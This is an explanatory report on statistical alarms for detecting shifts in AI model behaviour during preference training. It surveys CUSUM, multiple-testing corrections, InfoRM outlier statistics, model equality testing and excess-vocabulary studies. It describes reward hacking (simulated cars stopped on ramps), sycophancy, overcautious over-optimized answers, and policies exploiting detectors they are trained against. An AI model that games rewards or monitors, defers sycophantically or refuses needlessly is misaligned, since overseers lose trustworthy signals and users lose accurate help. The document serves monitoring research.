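In the goblin case, retiring the Nerdy personality would have cut the overall rate of the word "goblin" by about two thirds without any change to the model, assuming Nerdy's former users then saw the word as rarely as everyone else.

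When developers can't give both models the same prompts, they can calculate the rate for each type of prompt and average the rates, giving each type the same weight for both models. With May's shares as the weights, the example gives 5% in both months. This corrects only for changes in how common each type is, so a shift within "personal advice" from career questions to grief would still distort the result. In longer conversations, the user's later messages also depend on the model's earlier answers. Replaying recorded conversations, as OpenAI does before a release, avoids that problem.

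### False alarms when watching thousands of traits

Developers who don't know which trait will change may test thousands of words and phrases for changes in frequency. If nothing has changed, 10,000 tests at the 5% level will produce about 500 false alarms. If 50 traits have changed and the tests detect 80% of them, 40 of the nearly 540 alarms will be real shifts.

The simplest correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests. With 10,000 traits, a trait then counts as changed only if its p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large when nothing has changed, is below 0.000005. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. It also raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 4.56, so the sample needed to detect a rise from 5% to 8% grows from 1,050 answers to about 3,900, which is less than four times as many.

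Holm's method gives the same guarantee and can detect more real shifts. It divides the 5% level by 10,000 for the smallest p-value, by 9,999 for the next, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged traits. It finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/10,000, then flags the k traits with the smallest p-values. If it regularly flags about 100 traits, we should expect at most about five to be false alarms. That guarantee doesn't hold for every kind of dependence between tests, and words that tend to appear together can produce false alarms in bunches.

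*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies either method to all the comparisons, including those a user might prefer not to report. If developers first picked the ten most striking words and then corrected for only ten tests, they would lose most of the protection.

Another approach is to find candidates in one set of answers and test them on a fresh set. Of 500 false alarms, only about 25 would pass a second test at the 5% level. The fresh answers also give a better estimate of the shift's size, because the most striking results in the first set are often partly luck. Kaplan wrote new questions after a preliminary run had singled out two behaviors, and the measured drop in one of them shrank from about 18 points to 12. If someone names a single word before looking at the new data, as the safety researcher did with "goblin", the test needs no correction for thousands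 of other words.

### Watching a trait continuously

Developers may also want to follow a trait over time, during training or after release. The model's users may want to do this too, because companies sometimes update a model without changing its name. Repeating an ordinary test doesn't work well, because a daily test of new answers at the 5% level would give about 18 false alarms a year.

Factories have long used control charts, which typically set limits three standard errors from the normal rate. For a trait with a normal rate of 5%, measured on 1,000 answers a day, the upper limit is 7.1%. If the true rate jumped to 8%, the observed rate would cross that limit on about 86% of days. If it rose only to 6%, the observed rate would cross the limit on about 8% of days, because each day's result is compared with the limit separately and a long run of slightly high days is not taken into account.

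CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), a method E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up evidence over time. To detect a rise in a trait's frequency from 5% to 8%, one version adds ln 1.6 = 0.470 to a running total for each answer with the trait and subtracts 0.032 for each answer without it. If the total falls below zero, it resets to zero, so a long normal period can't cancel out later signs of a change. CUSUM signals a change when the total reaches a chosen threshold.

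At the old rate, the total falls by an average of 0.007 per answer, and at the new rate it rises by an average of 0.008. With a threshold of 11.5, false alarms occur on average no more than once in 100,000 answers, and detecting the change in rate takes about 1,400 answers. To watch 10,000 traits with the same overall limit on false alarms, developers can add ln 10,000 = 9.2 to the threshold, which delays detection by about 1,100 answers.

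CUSUM needs an accurate starting rate. In this version, the total tends to rise whenever the true rate is above 6.4%, so a trait whose normal rate was 7% would eventually set off the alarm even if the rate never changed. A change in users' prompts can also set it off, so the method works best when applied to a fixed set of prompts or separately to each type of prompt.

### A significant shift can be good or bad

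A significant result means that chance alone is an unlikely explanation for a difference, but the difference may still be tiny. With 8.3 million answers from each model, the basic test would usually detect a rise from 5% to 5.03%, which no user would notice. The test can also miss a real change. With 1,050 answers from each model, it misses a rise from 5% to 8% one time in five. When a comparison shows no significant change, Kaplan therefore also reports how large a change it could have missed.

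Developers train models in order to change them, so even a large and certain shift may be an improvement. A model that agrees with users more often may be agreeing with more users who are right. If it expresses doubt more often, it may be doing so where its answers are less reliable. If it recommends therapy more often, the extra recommendations may be going to people who just had a bad day, or to people who need help and weren't being directed to it before. The count would be the same in both cases, so someone has to read the answers alongside the prompts to find out which it is.

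## Tests of output statistics as an alarm

Counting a trait in a thousand answers works if developers know which trait to count and what rate is normal. Researchers have built detectors that don't require both pieces of information. Some compare a new policy with an already trusted one, and others search for differences between two large sets of texts.

### Comparison with a trusted policy

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) set an early version of this task in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. Their policies controlled simulated cars or chose restrictions during a simulated pandemic, and were trained on rewards that captured only part of the intended goal. In one traffic simulation, the goal was short commutes, but the reward was high average speed. Small policies merged their cars onto the highway, slowing the other traffic slightly. Larger policies stopped their cars on the ramp,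 which kept the highway fast but left the passengers stuck.

In four of nine such settings, performance dropped suddenly as the policies became larger, so the drop was hard to predict from earlier trends. Pan and colleagues then tested whether a detector could identify the bad policies without access to the true goal. They gave it one trusted policy with acceptable performance. At regular steps, the detector measured how much the trusted and unknown policies' action probabilities differed in the same situation. Its score was either the average of these differences or their range, the largest minus the smallest.

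The table shows how often a randomly chosen problematic policy scored higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Simulation and flaw in the reward | Policies (problematic) | Average difference | Range of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the ramp | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 57.1% |
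| Merging traffic, speed instead of commute time | 23 (7) | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Highway bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Neither score worked everywhere, and the researchers couldn't tell from the setup which to use. The range is large when a policy mostly acts like the trusted one but differs sharply at certain moments. A language model that changes its answers only when a user is mistaken would show a similar pattern, and an average over all its answers would understate the change.

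These percentages rest on few policies. The pandemic task has 42 pairs, each with one problematic and one acceptable policy. The range ranked 37 pairs correctly, and the average ranked 25. One of the researchers labeled the policies and left out the ambiguous ones, which probably made the task easier. The comparison also requires the trusted policy's action probabilities. An actual alarm would need a threshold, but this measure doesn't use one because it only ranks the policies.

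### Outliers in a reward model's internal space

For language models, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, looked for unusual answers in the internal numbers of a specially trained reward model. An ordinary reward model can keep any information about a text that helps it fit the labels. InfoRM compresses each text into a list of numbers S and maximizes

I(S; Y) − c · I(X; S | Y)

Here X is the text, Y is the labelers' preference, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term favors information that predicts the preference. The second penalizes whatever else S retains about the text, and c sets the strength of the penalty.

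The researchers found that answers from an over-optimized policy often lay far from the reference model's answers in this space. Their Cluster Separation Index groups the policy's answers into clusters, finds the distance dᵢ from each cluster's center to the nearest reference answer, and adds up the distances, weighted by the number of answers nᵢ in each cluster:

index = Σ nᵢ · dᵢ

If all 1,000 answers are in a cluster at a distance of 0.1, the index is 100. If 100 of them move to a new cluster at a distance of 5, the index rises to 590.

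In a run with an ordinary reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, the index jumped between training steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. To check what the outliers were, the researchers had GPT-4 label answers as over-optimized if they were too cautious, missed the user's intent or repeated themselves meaninglessly. Most of the answers it labeled over-optimized were outliers.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced the index with the proportion of answers that are outliers. They measured how far each answer lies from the reference model's average, adjusting for how much the reference answers vary in each direction. An answer counted as an outlier if fewer than 1% of reference answers would lie that far out. They tracked this proportion during reinforcement learning on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When the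 models were trained with an ordinary reward model, the proportion stayed low early on and then rose sharply. GPT-4's comparisons, which are more independent evidence of a problem than the outliers, also showed these models getting worse late in training.

This is the clearest 2025–2026 example of an output statistic tracked over successive checkpoints of preference training. It doesn't require naming a trait, but it does require training InfoRM, even if another reward model guides the policy. In ordinary reward models, outliers did not reliably correspond to bad answers. According to the 2024 paper, the monitoring also lags behind training and requires generating answers to a test set.

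Both statistics are poorly suited to detecting an increase in a trait that was already normal for the reference model. If agreement with mistaken users rises from 5% of answers to 50%, the cluster index may barely move, because each agreeing answer can still have a close neighbor among the reference answers. If answers are normally distributed in a space of 100 dimensions and training moves their average by one standard deviation along one dimension, the outlier share rises only from 1% to about 1.2%. Detecting that rise takes tens of thousands of answers. Comparing the two models' averages along that dimension would reveal the shift with about 16 answers from each, but someone would have to know which dimension to check.

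### Telling two models apart from samples

A different kind of test checks only whether two sets of answers come from the same model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents one for customers who pay a company to run a model and want to know whether the company has altered it. The test requires only answers to the same prompts from the service and from a reference copy of the model.

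It starts with a measure of similarity between two answers to the same prompt, the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic is

average similarity within set 1 + average similarity within set 2 − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If the same model wrote both sets, the three averages are about equal and the statistic is close to zero. Shuffling the answers between the two sets many times, and recomputing the statistic each time, shows how large a value chance can produce.

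The test compared models' continuations of 25 Wikipedia passages, using an average of ten continuations per passage from each model. It typically detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model 77.4% of the time. It also flagged 11 of 31 commercial services running Llama models in the summer of 2024, and testing each service cost less than $1.

The test's sensitivity makes it a poor alarm for preference training. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples of code. After only 42 training steps, the test detected a difference in the Wikipedia continuations more than half the time, although the code was unrelated to them. Preference training usually changes a model much more, so the test would go off after nearly every update without indicating what had changed.

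A similarity measure that considers only whether an answer shows a given trait would make the test more specific. The test would then estimate the squared difference between the two models' trait rates, averaged over prompts, so counting a trait is a special case of the same test. Other measures can reveal any difference between the models' outputs, given enough answers. The simplest of these counts only identical answers, and a small sample of long texts may not contain any.

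*DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking that a service runs the model it claims to run, describes a later alternative called the Rank-based Uniformity Test. For each prompt, the test takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from a local reference model, then ranks the service's answer among the others by its probability under the reference model, so it requires access to that model's probabilities. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely. If the service's answers too often ranked among the most probable, that could reveal the loss of variety that typicality bias predicts, but again it would not show which trait had replaced the missing answers.

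### Excess words in scientific abstracts

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) provide the largest demonstration that a corpus can reveal what single texts can't. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, they studied 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. For each of 26,657 words, they extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict the share of 2024 abstracts that would contain it, then compared the prediction with the actual share.

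"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as predicted. For a common word, the difference in percentage points is more informative than the ratio. "Potential" appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than predicted, which suggests that language models had processed at least 5.2% of all the abstracts. A set of 291 rarer words raised this minimum to 13.6%, and a separate set of ten common words, including "crucial" and "notably", gave 13.4%. The method can't identify which abstracts were processed, since people also use these words.

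Kobak and colleagues needed years of data from before the change, but they didn't need to know the words in advance or have examples of machine-written text. With more than a million abstracts a year, even trivial differences are statistically significant, so they used the earlier years to learn how much word use normally varies. From 2013 to 2019, no word exceeded its predicted frequency by more than one percentage point. A developer could similarly measure how much traits varied in past updates that caused no complaints, and set the alarm above that level.

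The researchers also had to separate changes in style from changes in subject, so they sorted 900 words by hand. The excess words were almost all content words, such as "respiratory", during the COVID pandemic and almost all style words in 2024. A developer whose users start asking about a new topic would have to do the same sorting.

A rise in a word's frequency gives only a lower bound because many machine-edited abstracts would have contained the word anyway. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, derive a tighter bound:

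share of machine-assisted texts ≥ (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with an expected 33%. Dividing this 17-point difference by the 67% of abstracts expected not to contain the word gives a lower bound of 25% on the share written with machine assistance. A well-chosen set of marker words gives an estimate of 31% for 2024 abstracts, about twice what earlier studies of frequency gaps had found. For full papers, the estimate was 89% by December 2025.

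These studies measure how widely people use language models. They don't show why the models overuse certain words, and they can't distinguish text written with a model from text by people who have picked up its vocabulary. They were also late as an alarm, because their evidence came from papers published after the models were in wide use.

### Searching for differences that nobody has named

Word counts can't detect a change that has no characteristic vocabulary. VibeCheck, a method for comparing chat models, uses a language model to read pairs of answers and propose traits that distinguish the models, such as friendliness or formality. A panel of other language models then judges which answer shows more of each trait. The method rates each trait by how well the judges agree, how well the trait predicts which model wrote an answer, and how well it predicts which answer users preferred. A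 trait that distinguishes the new model and that users prefer is a natural candidate for amplification.

Older methods for describing how two sets of texts differ have the same two steps. One model reads a sample and proposes a description, such as "gives more warnings", and another checks whether it holds in the remaining texts. The second step matters because a language model can easily suggest a plausible difference that isn't there.

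The first step is likely to miss small shifts. Suppose a trait has risen from 5% to 8% of answers, and the proposing model reads 50 old answers and 50 new ones. We would expect the trait in two or three of the old answers and four of the new ones, and the new set would contain more cases only about two times in three. The proposing model is better suited to finding a large, unexpected change than a small increase in something common.

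Sparse autoencoders can help researchers compare two models using all of their answers. These are small networks that represent a language model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something recognizable, such as apologies or legal language. Researchers can have a third model read both models' answers and count how often each feature is active in each set. This resembles the excess-word method but can detect differences in meaning as well as vocabulary. Because it tests thousands of features, it needs the same protection against false alarms, and someone still has to work out what each flagged feature represents.

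No published work seems to have applied VibeCheck, or a comparison of autoencoder features, to successive checkpoints of a preference-training run to see whether it would have raised an alarm. Both methods could be run on stored answers, so the obstacle is not mainly technical.

### Objections to statistical alarms

A developer can't detect a change in something that nobody thought to measure. Broad searches are the best way to address this, and the abstracts show that one can find "delves" without a list of suspected words. But a search only finds changes in the features it measures, so word counts wouldn't reveal that a model endorses more mistakes if it does so in ordinary language. Lamparth and colleagues suggest a more limited remedy for corrections to a reward model, which is to optimize at least two different reference models with the corrected reward and report changes in length,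 confidence and sycophancy alongside accuracy. Measuring known traits that tend to change together is a sensible minimum, and a broad search can supplement it.

Intended improvements also set off the alarm. Developers can reduce this problem by writing down before training which traits they expect to change, in which direction and by how much. Someone then needs to read the answers if a trait changes unexpectedly or an expected change goes too far. If developers suspect that a particular reward caused the change, they can train a second policy without it and compare the two, since both will share most of the intended improvements. Lamparth and colleagues prove that measuring real quality and several traits on the trained policy's own answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere. But real quality is hard to measure, and style statistics can't replace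 that measurement.

The reference model may itself be biased. Pan and colleagues' detectors and both InfoRM statistics treat the reference as normal, so they would not flag any bias it already has. In Yang and colleagues' open models, for example, most of the rise in social sycophancy came during supervised fine-tuning, before preference training began. One remedy is to use an older model, or human writing, as a second baseline. Human writing becomes less useful as a baseline as people adopt models' habits, and Holzwarth and colleagues warn that extrapolating the pre-ChatGPT trend becomes less reliable with time.

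Some tests for sycophancy don't need a reference model. A developer can ask the model the same factual questions with and without a user's mistaken suggestion. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when the suggestion is present, the model is deferring to users, regardless of what its predecessor did. Length and word choice have no comparable standard of correctness, so choosing a baseline for them still depends partly on a judgment about what users need.

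An overall rate can also hide a large change in a small group. The "goblin" count became informative once OpenAI split it by personality. In the biomedical papers, the estimated share with machine assistance in 2025 ranged from 28% for the United Kingdom to 85% for South Korea. Kobak and colleagues used the same marker words for every group to keep the comparison fair, which could miss words that only one group's texts overuse. Splitting the data works well when developers know the groups, but it is harder when a group has no label, as with users who hold a particular false belief. Developers can write test prompts for such users only if they have thought of that group.

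A statistic loses its value once it becomes a target, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Researchers who learned that "delves" suggests machine writing began to avoid it, so its frequency stopped being a good guide, though Holzwarth and colleagues could still use hundreds of less notorious words. Miao and colleagues penalized distance from the reference answers during training. The resulting policies had very few outliers, but training had directly reduced that quantity. GPT-4 also rated their answers better, which is more convincing evidence. On the harmlessness prompts with Llama 2 7B, the policy trained with the penalty won 39% of comparisons against the one trained without it, lost 16% and tied the rest.

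Pan and colleagues warned in 2022 that a policy trained against a detector will exploit its weaknesses. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a related process in which policies and their evaluators adapt to each other and come to share blind spots. Developers can therefore keep some statistics out of training. This helps, but a statistic can still become misleading if developers use it to choose between models. Suppose ten training runs all produce a trait rate of 5%, and developers estimate each rate from 1,050 answers. The lowest estimate will be about 4% on average, by chance alone. Measuring the selected model again on fresh answers would reveal that error, but not a blind spot in the grader.

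### Caught before release or explained afterwards

There appears to be no published case of a statistical alarm catching a preference-driven rise in verbosity, sycophancy or hedging before a model's release. InfoRM's outlier statistics come closest. During training with a reward model learned from human preferences, they flagged degraded answers, including overcautious and repetitive ones. The 2024 paper also describes a procedure for stopping training automatically when the cluster index rises. But the policies were experimental and not meant for release, and the failures were severe enough to make individual answers look unusual.

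The evidence on this question is weaker for the other detectors. Pan and colleagues tested theirs on policies they had already labeled. Gao and colleagues found altered models in services that were already running, and the excess-word studies measured a change in published papers. Huang and Cai tracked yielding to users across checkpoints, but only in models that developers had already released.

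OpenAI also made its goblin counts after a launch, and they helped only to explain the habit. The company contrasts this habit with bugs that show up in a failed evaluation or a sudden jump in a training metric. OpenAI says the investigation led to new tools for auditing behavior, but its post gives no results from using them on a later model.

Williams and colleagues' forecasts for GPT-5.4 are a prospective test, but they did not cover answer length or general sycophancy, and they did not predict the rise in emotional reliance. OpenAI also tested GPT-5 for sycophancy before release and found an improvement. This shows that developers can measure sycophancy in time, but it does not show that the measurement would have stopped a bad update.

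Companies may have caught such shifts without reporting them. A developer who notices and fixes growing verbosity in a checkpoint has little reason to publish that, but would be expected to explain a public failure. The published record therefore probably understates how often these checks work, though we can't tell by how much.

Small models would make a direct test feasible. One group could train several policies from the same reference model, some on labels that favor a hidden trait in 55% of mixed pairs and others on balanced labels. A second group, given only the answers from each checkpoint, would fix its statistics and thresholds in advance and report any alarms as training proceeds. The results would show how early the alarms detect the trait, whether they do so before a person reading the answers would notice it, and how often they go off for policies trained on balanced labels.
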